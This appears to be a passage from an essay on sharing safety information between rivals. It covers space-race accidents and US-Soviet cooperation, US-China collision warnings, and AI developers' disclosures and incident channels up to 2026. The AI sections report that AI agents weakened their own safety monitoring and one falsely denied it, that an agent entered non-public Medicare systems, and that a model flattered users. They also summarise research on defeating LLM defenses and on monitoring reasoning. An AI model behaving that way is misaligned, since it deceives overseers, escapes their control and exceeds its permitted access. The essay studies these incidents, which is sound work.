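The US government's response is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse set up under an executive order of June 2026. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily, and *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes its purpose as coordinating their searches for flaws so that they don't interfere with one another. Gold Eagle has already begun collecting flaws and ranking them by urgency, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). In Europe, a law that took effect on September 11 requires makers of digital products to send the authorities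 a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues for going further and coordinating disclosure internationally, at a time when both the United States and China are using AI to find flaws. Collecting flaws centrally is risky because a list of unfixed flaws is very valuable to a thief, as the Shadow Brokers showed. It also requires companies to trust a government that keeps some flaws secret for its own use. *Policy Pulse* warned in June that a federal clearinghouse could compete with the existing practice of reporting flaws directly to the people who can fix them.

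## The space race: hidden deaths and a joint flight

The Soviet Union kept the death of Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old cosmonaut in training, secret for 25 years. It gained no advantage over its rivals by doing so, unlike an agency that hides a software flaw, because the cause of his death had no military use.

### Two oxygen fires

On March 23, 1961, Bondarenko was near the end of a ten-day isolation exercise in a sealed, oxygen-enriched chamber. He took off his medical sensors, cleaned his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and threw the wool away without looking. It landed on an electric hot plate, and his suit caught fire. Materials that hardly burn in ordinary air burn fiercely in concentrated oxygen. The pressure difference held the hatch shut, so the doctor on duty needed several minutes to open it. Bondarenko died of his burns hours later. Yuri Gagarin made the first human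 spaceflight 20 days after the fire.

In *Uncovering Soviet Disasters*, Oberg (1988) traces how the story came out. A cosmonaut's 1977 book included a sketch of a "young Valentin" who had left the program, with no hint that he was dead. Soviet émigrés published rough accounts of the accident in 1982 and 1984. One was a surgeon who remembered treating a burned lieutenant under another name. The newspaper *Izvestia* finally identified Bondarenko in April 1986.

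By then the United States had had a similar fire. On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch on the ground in the first crewed Apollo spacecraft. A wire sparked near flammable material, and flames filled the cabin in ten seconds, according to Scientific American's *Apollo 1*. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died in less than a minute.

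In orbit the cabin would have held pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, not much more than the 3 pounds per square inch of oxygen in ordinary air at sea level. For the rehearsal NASA filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure, to check for leaks, so the crew sat in more than five times as much oxygen as ordinary air contains.

Oberg argues that knowing an oxygen fire had killed a cosmonaut might have been enough to prevent the American fire. Both cabins contained materials that burn easily in oxygen, and neither had a quick-release hatch or good firefighting equipment.

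But NASA already had plenty of warnings. In *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, Charles counts at least seven earlier oxygen-related fires in American test facilities. Three happened during uncrewed tests of Apollo's life-support equipment. Three more injured people testing cabin atmospheres for the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft, and a fire in a high-pressure Navy chamber killed two divers in 1965. According to RealClearHistory's *Soviet Fire That Might've Saved Apollo 1* (2017), the spacecraft's builder, North American Aviation, had advised against tests at such high pressure. NASA had also debated pure oxygen at length and chosen it to save weight.

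Charles adds two cases in which NASA knew of a Soviet mistake and was slow to learn from it. The Soviets flew two missions in 1964 and 1965 with no way for the crew to escape a failing rocket, and in 1971 three cosmonauts without pressure suits died when their cabin lost its air. The Soviets corrected both practices in public view. After the Space Shuttle's first test flights, NASA flew its crews without an escape system or pressure suits, and it brought back the suits only after losing *Challenger* in 1986.

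A cosmonaut's death might still have frightened managers more than burned equipment did. If disclosure had changed anything, it would most likely have been the rehearsal, since NASA could have filled the cabin with air on the ground without adding weight to the spacecraft. But managers could easily have dismissed Bondarenko's accident, because Apollo had no hot plate and its crew wouldn't be throwing cotton wool. I'd put the chance that disclosure would have saved the three Americans well below even.

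The first spacewalk, in March 1965, offers a better case for disclosure. Alexei Leonov's suit stiffened in the vacuum, and he had to let air out of it before he could get back inside. The Soviets publicly described the walk as easy, and according to Oberg the cosmonauts took nearly ten years to admit that they had faked their reports. The first American spacewalk, that June, went well enough to support the false impression. A year later Eugene Cernan overheated and could barely see through his fogged visor as he struggled to work outside Gemini 9. NASA had seven warnings about oxygen fires but almost no experience of working outside a spacecraft, so it would have learned something new from an honest Soviet account.

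### What the two countries exchanged during the race

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged some information while they were racing to the Moon. In March 1962 President Kennedy sent the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, a list of possible joint projects. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, and the Soviet academician Anatoly Blagonravov then reached an agreement in Geneva on June 8. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of its cooperation with the Soviets (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), the Cuban missile crisis delayed the announcement until December, and the details took until the following summer to settle.

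The agreement covered three projects but left out Kennedy's proposal that each country place tracking equipment on the other's territory. By March 1965, when Dryden reported to Congress, the two countries had done only part of what they had planned.

| Project | Plan | Done by March 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Coordinate weather satellites and exchange their data | A cable between Moscow and a suburb of Washington carried weather data from October 1964 |
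| Earth's magnetic field | Map it with coordinated satellites | Ground observatories exchanged data |
| Communications | Bounce radio signals off Echo II, an American balloon satellite | 34 sessions from Britain to the Soviet Union, with no signals sent the other way |

The Soviets also photographed Echo II as it inflated and sent NASA the pictures. NASA wanted radar data more, but the Soviets had never promised it and did not supply it. Dryden called the whole arrangement "limited coordination of programs and exchange of information rather than true cooperation." Ezell and Ezell report that the Soviets had ignored every proposal that would have let Americans see Soviet hardware.

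These projects carried little risk of spillover, because neither side needed the other's weather reports to reach the Moon. But they did little for crew safety. The negotiators did agree to publish a joint work on space medicine, which could have helped, but it did not come out until 1975 and 1976.

On September 20, 1963, Kennedy proposed a joint US-Soviet expedition to the Moon, asking the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight there should be a matter of national competition. The year before, Khrushchev had told an American editor that such a trip was technically possible and that the obstacle was the military character of space rockets. These rockets were closely related to nuclear missiles, so engineers planning a joint flight would have learned about each other's weapons. Khrushchev's son later said that his father was coming round to the idea.

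Nobody can tell whether he would have accepted. Kennedy died in November, and Congress soon barred NASA from spending money on a joint Moon landing without its consent. James Webb, NASA's administrator, argued in 1964 that a bigger American lead would make the Soviets more willing to cooperate. Webb may have been partly right, but close cooperation came only after the Americans had won the race to the Moon.

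### The duty to warn and rescue astronauts

Governments were more willing to promise help in an emergency. The Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on the day of the Apollo 1 fire, calls astronauts "envoys of mankind." It requires a country to give all possible help to foreign astronauts who have an accident or land there, and to return them safely and promptly. Astronauts in space must also help one another. A government that discovers anything in space that could endanger astronauts must immediately tell other governments or the UN secretary-general.

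The Rescue Agreement of 1968 is more specific. A government that learns a crew is in distress must notify the country that launched it and the UN secretary-general. If the crew has come down on that government's territory, the government must start a rescue immediately. If the crew is at sea, countries that can help must, where necessary, do so. Governments must also return spacecraft that land on their territory if the owner asks. This rule protected each side from losing a secret design through an accident.

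The duty to report dangers applies to phenomena in outer space, such as a burst of radiation. It would not have covered a fire in a training chamber in Moscow, and it probably doesn't cover a faulty valve in a government's own spacecraft. Like the nuclear accident agreements of 1971 and 1986, these treaties mainly cover emergencies.

### A docking system with no junior partner

The promise to rescue astronauts in space had little practical value while American and Soviet spacecraft could not dock with each other. In May 1972 the two governments agreed to develop a common docking system and test it in a joint flight, the Apollo-Soyuz Test Project.

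By then the Moon race was over. Americans had landed in July 1969, and NASA's *U.S. - Soviet Agreement* (1971) records that the two sides agreed in January 1971 to exchange lunar samples. Under the first section's rule for sharing, spillover does less harm when the prize is smaller. NASA was also about to retire the Apollo spacecraft, so the spacecraft's secrets were losing their value.

In the older docking systems, one ship pushed a probe into a cone on the other. Two ships with probes could not dock to rescue each other, and one ship always had the passive role. American and Soviet engineers designed a replacement in which each ship carried a ring with three guide plates that fitted into the gaps between the plates on the other ring. The active ship extended its ring, latches caught the other ship, and the ring pulled back until a second set of latches locked the two together. Either ship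 could take the active role. Apollo did so for the first docking in July 1975, and Soyuz did so for the second.

The two sides had to agree only on the parts that touched. Each built its own mechanism behind the ring; the Americans used hydraulic shock absorbers and the Soviets used an electromechanical system. The Combined Cipher Machine had followed the same principle.

The air inside the ships was a harder problem. NASA described Apollo's atmosphere as pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, whereas Soyuz used a nitrogen-oxygen mixture at 14.7. An astronaut who moved too quickly from Soyuz to Apollo could get the bends, as divers do when they surface too fast. NASA built an airlock between the ships, and the Soviets agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz to about two-thirds of normal, which made the transfer much quicker. The Soviets also made flame-resistant clothing for the cosmonauts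 who would visit Apollo. Fourteen years after Bondarenko's death, each side had to know how the other prevented oxygen fires.

### What the Soviets told NASA about Soyuz 11

American engineers also wanted to know why three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11. On June 30, 1971, Georgy Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev were returning from the first space station. Their capsule landed normally, but the recovery team found them dead in their seats.

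Two weeks later a Soviet commission announced that the cabin had lost pressure because a seal had failed. NASA was about to launch Apollo 15 and asked whether its spacecraft could have the same problem. According to Ezell and Ezell, Boris Petrov, a senior Soviet space official, replied that the defect was specific to Soyuz and couldn't affect Apollo, but he didn't identify the part. Without that detail, his assurance was useful only if NASA believed him.

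In October 1973, Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director of the joint project, gave the full explanation. Twelve explosive charges were supposed to separate two parts of the spacecraft by firing in sequence. They fired all at once, and at an altitude of 168 kilometers the shock opened a valve that should have stayed shut until the capsule was near the ground. The loss of air killed the crew within about 30 seconds. Bushuyev also described the remedies, which included pressure suits for the crew and a valve that took fewer turns to close by hand. Houston's specialists checked his account against the Soviet flight data and found the two consistent.

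Bushuyev apparently had to persuade many people in Moscow that the Americans needed these details. Ezell and Ezell regard the briefing as an important step toward trust, even though the fault didn't threaten the joint flight. The briefing revealed far more than the Soviets had been willing to say in 1971.

The Soviets were less honest about failures that didn't concern the joint mission. At the same meeting Petrov told NASA that they had never planned to send a crew to Salyut 2, a space station launched that April, and that another satellite, Cosmos 557, had nothing to do with human spaceflight. In fact Salyut 2 was a military station meant for a crew, and Cosmos 557 was a failed civilian one. In August 1974 Soyuz 15 couldn't dock with a station and came home after two days. Bushuyev called the flight a test of automatic docking equipment that the joint mission wouldn't use. He was right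 about the equipment but didn't mention that the crew had been supposed to board the station, which was also military.

American openness also hindered cooperation. Before Soyuz 16, the Soviet dress rehearsal for the joint flight, the Soviets offered to tell NASA the launch date five days ahead if it kept the news from reporters. NASA decided that it couldn't withhold information about a joint activity from the press and asked not to be told. It learned of the launch only afterward, according to Ezell and Ezell.

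### American worries about safety and technology

After Soyuz 15, Senator William Proxmire asked NASA for a full safety review. He objected to risking astronauts' lives for what he saw as an intangible diplomatic benefit. *Aviation Week* had already reported that astronauts considered Soyuz in some ways less capable than the American Mercury capsule of the early 1960s. They held this view partly because ground controllers did much of the flying on Soyuz, while Apollo's crews were used to doing it themselves. The engineers dealt with such doubts by exchanging safety reports on each system that could endanger the other crew.

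Another scare came in April 1975, three months before the joint flight, when a Soyuz rocket failed and its two cosmonauts landed on a mountainside. Soviet engineers told the Americans privately that someone had miswired the bolts that separated two stages of the rocket. The joint mission, which was going to use a newer model of the rocket, went ahead.

Critics also feared that the Soviets would pick up American technology at American expense, and members of Congress asked what NASA would have to show for its $250 million if the Soviets dropped out. The docking design limited what either side could learn from the hardware. But Soviet engineers spent months watching how NASA organized a complicated project, which may have been more useful to them than any component. Americans gained access to Baikonur, the Soviet launch site, to check their radio equipment, and saw much more of the Soviet program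 than they had in the 1960s. I know of no evidence that the exchange changed the military balance.

### Prestige as a reason for secrecy

The Soviets told American engineers about the miswired bolts but did not tell Soviet citizens until 1983. They had also told the Americans about the leak on Soyuz 11, but according to Oberg, its details had still not appeared in the Soviet media when he wrote in the late 1980s. If officials had mainly been protecting technology, they would have hidden these faults from NASA first.

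Prestige explains this better. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart has studied it as a motive in international competition over new technologies, in which countries want others to see them as leaders. A state can gain prestige from a technology of little military use, and it can lose some through a public failure even if a rival learns nothing from it. Under the first section's rule, this loss is a political cost.

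Soviet officials treated spaceflight as a display. Victor Yevsikov, an engineer who had helped develop the Soyuz heat shield and later emigrated, wrote that some launches were "almost exclusively for propaganda purposes." His example was Soyuz 1, on which Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967 when his parachute failed. By Yevsikov's account, the Communist Party ordered the flight although all four test launches had gone wrong. Smithsonian Magazine contrasts the secrecy about how Komarov died with the open investigation of the Apollo fire three months earlier. During that investigation, however, a senator revealed that NASA had withheld from Congress a harsh internal review of North American Aviation's work.

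Military secrecy is the main alternative explanation. The same organizations built missiles and spacecraft, and officials used to classifying everything may not have considered whether a particular accident mattered. In October 1960 a missile exploded on its pad at Baikonur and killed scores of people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Hiding that disaster had an obvious military purpose, and officials could have hidden Bondarenko's death five months later out of habit.

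But habit doesn't explain the retouched photographs, such as a 1961 group portrait from which Soviet publishers removed the face of Grigory Nelyubov, a leading cosmonaut. The program had expelled him after a scuffle with a military patrol. Showing him would have revealed nothing about rockets, only that one of the heroes had misbehaved. The secrecy also harmed the program's image somewhat, because Westerners filled the gaps with stories of cosmonauts who had died in orbit. Oberg investigated a long list of these stories in 1972 and 1973 and found no truth in any of the supposed deaths in flight.

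In retirement, Khrushchev came to see the case for openness. After the Soyuz 11 accident, he said that the Soviet Union should announce the cause and tell the United States, since Americans were exploring space too. When Bondarenko died, Khrushchev was still in power and Gagarin's flight was only weeks away, so disclosure would have harmed him far more than it would in retirement.

### The Wolf Amendment

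The United States and China have had no equivalent of Apollo-Soyuz, largely because American law restricts such cooperation. Since 2011 Congress has attached the Wolf Amendment to NASA's annual funding. As Klein (2026) explains in *OMB Moves The Wolf Amendment Government-Wide*, the amendment bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress authorizes it or the FBI certifies the activity. To certify it, the FBI has to find that the contact won't pass on technology with security or economic implications and won't involve officials directly responsible for human rights abuses.

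The law still allows meetings with many countries present, and NASA has obtained permission for narrow exchanges. In early 2021, it swapped orbital data with China so that their spacecraft around Mars wouldn't collide. But every new contact needs permission, which makes it hard to build the familiarity that American and Soviet engineers had by 1973. An engineer can't easily find out whether a Chinese counterpart has something useful to share, because that conversation itself needs approval.

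In May 2026 the White House budget office and more than 40 agencies proposed similar limits for all federal assistance programs, according to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). China Daily reports that a stopgap spending measure has blocked the rule until December 11.

### Collision warnings between the United States and China

Satellite owners have to avoid collisions whether or not they are on good terms, because the fragments from a collision would threaten everyone's satellites. More than 14,000 satellites are now in orbit, along with about 40,000 tracked pieces of debris larger than ten centimeters, according to *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia* (Tsyrulneva, 2026).

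When two satellites are due to pass dangerously close, at least one should move. If both operators move their satellites without telling each other, they may create a new collision risk. They therefore need to share which satellite will move, but they don't have to reveal what either one is for.

For years these messages went only from NASA to China. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, recalled in *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* that NASA would tell the Chinese, "You hold still, we'll maneuver around you." China complained more publicly in December 2021, telling the UN secretary-general that two Starlink satellites, run by the American company SpaceX, had come too close to its space station. It cited the Outer Space Treaty's duty to report dangers to astronauts. The United States replied that the approaches had not met its threshold for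 a warning and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact beforehand.

On October 1, 2025, China's space agency initiated contact with NASA about a possible collision, recommending that NASA's satellite not maneuver and offering to move its own. Drew said this had never happened before. Other people at the conference where he spoke also saw signs that China was more willing to coordinate, but The Space Review found it unclear whether China had changed its policy on principle or simply had more to lose now that it was launching large groups of satellites. The motive may not matter much for safety, because a country that gives warnings to protect its own satellites has a reason to keep giving them.

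Coordination between satellite operators is still patchy. In December 2025 SpaceX complained that a satellite from a new Chinese launch had passed about 200 meters from one of its own without prior coordination. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Starlink satellites were making hundreds of thousands of avoidance maneuvers, and that SpaceX's proposed remedy depended on cooperation from rivals. Radar can show where a satellite is, but other operators can learn where it is about to go only if its operator tells them. SpaceX regards unshared ephemeris data, meaning satellites' predicted paths, as the main collision hazard in low orbit, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026).

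That knowledge is also useful to an attacker. In September 2026 the US Space Force confirmed that it had put weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *China urges US to 'stop preparing for war in outer space'* (2026). In late October China tested part of a weapon that could attack other satellites, according to Cook's *How China's space weapons could threaten America* (2026). Civilian operators can publish their satellites' planned maneuvers at little risk, but military commanders now have more reason to keep theirs secret, even though a collision with a military satellite would leave just as much debris.

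## AI developers and governments, 2023–2026

When frontier AI developers release a model, they publish test scores that show competitors as well as customers how far they have got. They also publish many protective techniques, and they sometimes report accidents or warn one another of weaknesses. Since 2023, however, the leading American developers have kept secret most of what they know about making models more capable.

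### What the leading companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on its GPT-3 model gave the model's size, its architecture and the mix of text it was trained on. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out all three. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason.

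Google had given away more in 2017, when its researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly every later language model. By 2025 Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper's sources also said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of looking hostile. A person close to the company denied that it suppresses such papers.

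The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in late 2025. The researchers revised their questions between editions, and harder questions may explain part of the fall.

Companies also hide know-how that their products could reveal. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Competitors could have trained their own models on the full text.

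### What open-weight developers still release

Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a way to get similar results. Its R1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the numbers that training produced and run or modify the model. DeepSeek's paper explained the training step by step. The model writes a group of answers to the same math problem, and a program checks which are right. Each answer then gets a value that depends on how it compares with the rest of the group:

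value = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers get a value of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. With this method, an early version of R1 raised its score on a difficult math competition from 15.6% to 71%.

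DeepSeek also described two approaches that hadn't worked, which saved other developers from trying them. The United States had secretly offered France similar help with warheads, but DeepSeek made its advice public.

Even open-weight developers don't publish everything. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, have published weights and technical reports but not their training data. Publishing weights also carries a risk that publishing a paper doesn't. Users can train away a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, and the developer can't take the model back once people have downloaded it.

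These companies have commercial reasons to be open, since free models attract users. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes the economist Martin Chorzempa as saying that Chinese developers can influence the world market without matching American companies in every area. By October 2026, the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% early in the year.

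The Chinese government may limit this openness as its companies catch up. It has proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to its list of controlled exports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries responsible said they wanted to prevent AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, while allowing normal international exchanges.

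### Published safety research and accident reports

The leading companies share protective techniques more freely. In early 2025 Anthropic described filters that screen both the questions put to a model and its answers. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%, but running the model took about 24% more computing. Any competitor could copy the idea, but Anthropic lost little by explaining it because a filter doesn't make the underlying model more capable.

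Researchers from competing companies also write papers together. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations wrote that people can catch some bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning. They warned that some kinds of training could make that reasoning useless as evidence and asked developers to check for this. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from the same three companies and several universities attacked 12 published defenses for language models. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most of the defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

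Companies have also published some useful accident reports. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Other companies that trained models on user ratings could learn of the risk from this report.

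### Exchanges between competitors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and dangerous capabilities. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings the members have exchanged or whether anyone acted on them.

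In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often but made more mistakes.

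These tests covered only models that the public could already use. As Felstead points out, this limited their value, because neither company could warn the other before a release. But it also kept spillover low. Wired reported that at about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. The companies could therefore cooperate on safety testing even while they competed over other uses of a model.

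AI developers also cooperate to prevent copying by distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such campaigns.

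The US government joined in on September 8, when three of its agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious copying. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). This cooperation may improve safety, because a copied model can lack the original's safeguards. But it also protects the American companies' market from shared competitors, so they have a reason to cooperate even if they don't care about accidents.

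### The antitrust worry

American competition law bans agreements "in restraint of trade," and AI companies say they are unsure what it allows them to do together. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, including those that fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason," which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

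Felstead finds that safety work could raise all of these problems. Two companies might agree on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research, or one might leave business customers to the other to avoid duplicating work. They might also reveal launch dates while discussing unreleased models. Restricting output is the hardest problem, because an agreement to pause development after a dangerous test result is an agreement to produce less. Felstead applies the law to four versions of a pause that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed.

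| How the pause works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails a test | High, since a court might treat it as automatically illegal |
| Each company promises an auditor they all use that it will pause when told of a failure | Uncertain, though the companies could argue for the rule of reason |
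| A law requires the pause | None |

Felstead suggests that Congress could reduce these risks by extending a 1993 law that applies the rule of reason to joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would need a narrow exception for temporary safety pauses. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability.

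Regulators could act faster. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and could issue new ones that explicitly protect safety work. A company can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan in advance. Neither step would stop a private company from suing.

Antitrust law better explains the lack of joint pauses than the lack of accident reports. Felstead thinks most safety collaboration, including shared incident reports, would probably survive a court challenge, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without any new exemption. Legal uncertainty can still discourage cautious companies, and it gives those that don't want to share a respectable excuse. But a broad exemption would also be risky, because companies could present agreements that mainly keep out new competitors as safety measures.

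### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic kept the model from the public because attackers could have used it to find the same flaws. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organizations so they could repair their software first. They included Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, as well as Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI. OpenAI was not among the launch partners. Bloomberg reported two weeks later that, despite the restrictions, a few unauthorized users had reached the model through a contractor's systems.

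Anthropic reported the flaws privately to the software's maintainers, who had repaired fewer than 1% of them by the time of the announcement. For many of the unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, which is a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work backward from the code to the text, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the company had that exact document in April. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of notifying the maintainer.

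This partly solves the problem, raised in the first section, that proving you have information may give it away. But a fingerprint proves only that a document existed, not that the flaw described in it is real or serious. To judge that, readers had to rely on the flaws Anthropic had already described in full and on its partners' word.

The announcement also revealed Anthropic's progress. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treated the safety warning as news about the race with China. He welcomed Mythos as a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*.

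Project Glasswing also shows how a company can help a rival country without giving it the contested technology. Linux runs on Chinese computers as well as American ones, and anyone can install a fix for it. But no Chinese company was among the launch partners, so Chinese software makers couldn't use the model to check their own code. A fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack computers still running the old one.

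### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

Unlike Anthropic, which was warning about flaws in other people's software, OpenAI has had to report what its own systems did. By October 16, 2026, it had published 19 cases in which its agents, models that carry out tasks on computers on their own, had misbehaved. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

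During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any individual patient's records, EconoTimes reported. But the Australian government didn't hear about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

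For about three months, Australian officials therefore had no reason to search their records for the intrusion or to close the gap the model had used. A private warning to the Australian government would have revealed nothing to OpenAI's competitors, so spillover can't explain the delay. OpenAI's staff may not have recognized the breach until later, but if they knew in June, they most likely waited out of embarrassment and fear of regulation.

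On October 20 OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Other developers could still use OpenAI's account to check whether their own agents can change the systems that monitor them.

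Publishing such reports can expose AI developers to tighter regulation. The title of Information Age's article suggests that the Medicare breach led Australia to plan tighter rules for AI. WANO avoids this problem in the nuclear industry by sharing reports only among operators. But a confidential exchange among AI companies would not have helped Australia, because the victim was outside the industry.

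### What incident-reporting laws require

Several governments no longer leave this decision entirely to the companies.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
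| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 to take effect in 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours |
| The European Union's AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of infrastructure and serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

California's law probably didn't cover the Medicare breach, because nobody was hurt. An agent that deceives its developer and weakens its monitoring comes closer to being covered, but the developer must report this only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer itself has to judge whether the incident meets these conditions.

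These laws also require companies to report to governments, but not to competitors or foreign victims. California will publish an anonymized annual summary starting in 2027. By then, most developers will have replaced the models involved. The nuclear operators' database, by contrast, lets every member read about a failed component while still using the same type of component.

### What safety institutes share with each other

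In late 2023, Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test AI models, and in April 2024 they agreed to work together. By the end of that year, the institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their findings, before the models were released to the public.

A wider network, whose founding members included the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In their first joint exercise, members tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, accuracy and multilingual ability. Nobody had to reveal secrets to take part, because the model was public and the abilities tested were harmless. In 2025 the members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

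The institutes have also told companies about security flaws in their products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two previously unknown flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. Used together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Sharing the flaws was easy to justify because the institute doesn't sell models and only OpenAI could repair the product.

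China wasn't a founding member of the network. The American institute has tested Chinese models anyway, because anyone can download them. In September 2025 it reported that agents based on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek could learn from the results, but the institute presented them as a warning to customers. Chinese engineers would have had reason to wonder whether the report was meant to improve safety or to promote American companies.

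### The American–Chinese incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American export restrictions. The two governments didn't agree to a new round until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, said the US-China AI talks were worth holding because they could show Americans where China's AI was going and where it was failing. This could help them understand Chinese vulnerabilities and even "how to exploit it," she said (quoted in Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument makes the talks easier to defend in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

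Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20, 2026. Officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* in Hürriyet Daily News. Five days later the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirmed both the next day and reported a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible."

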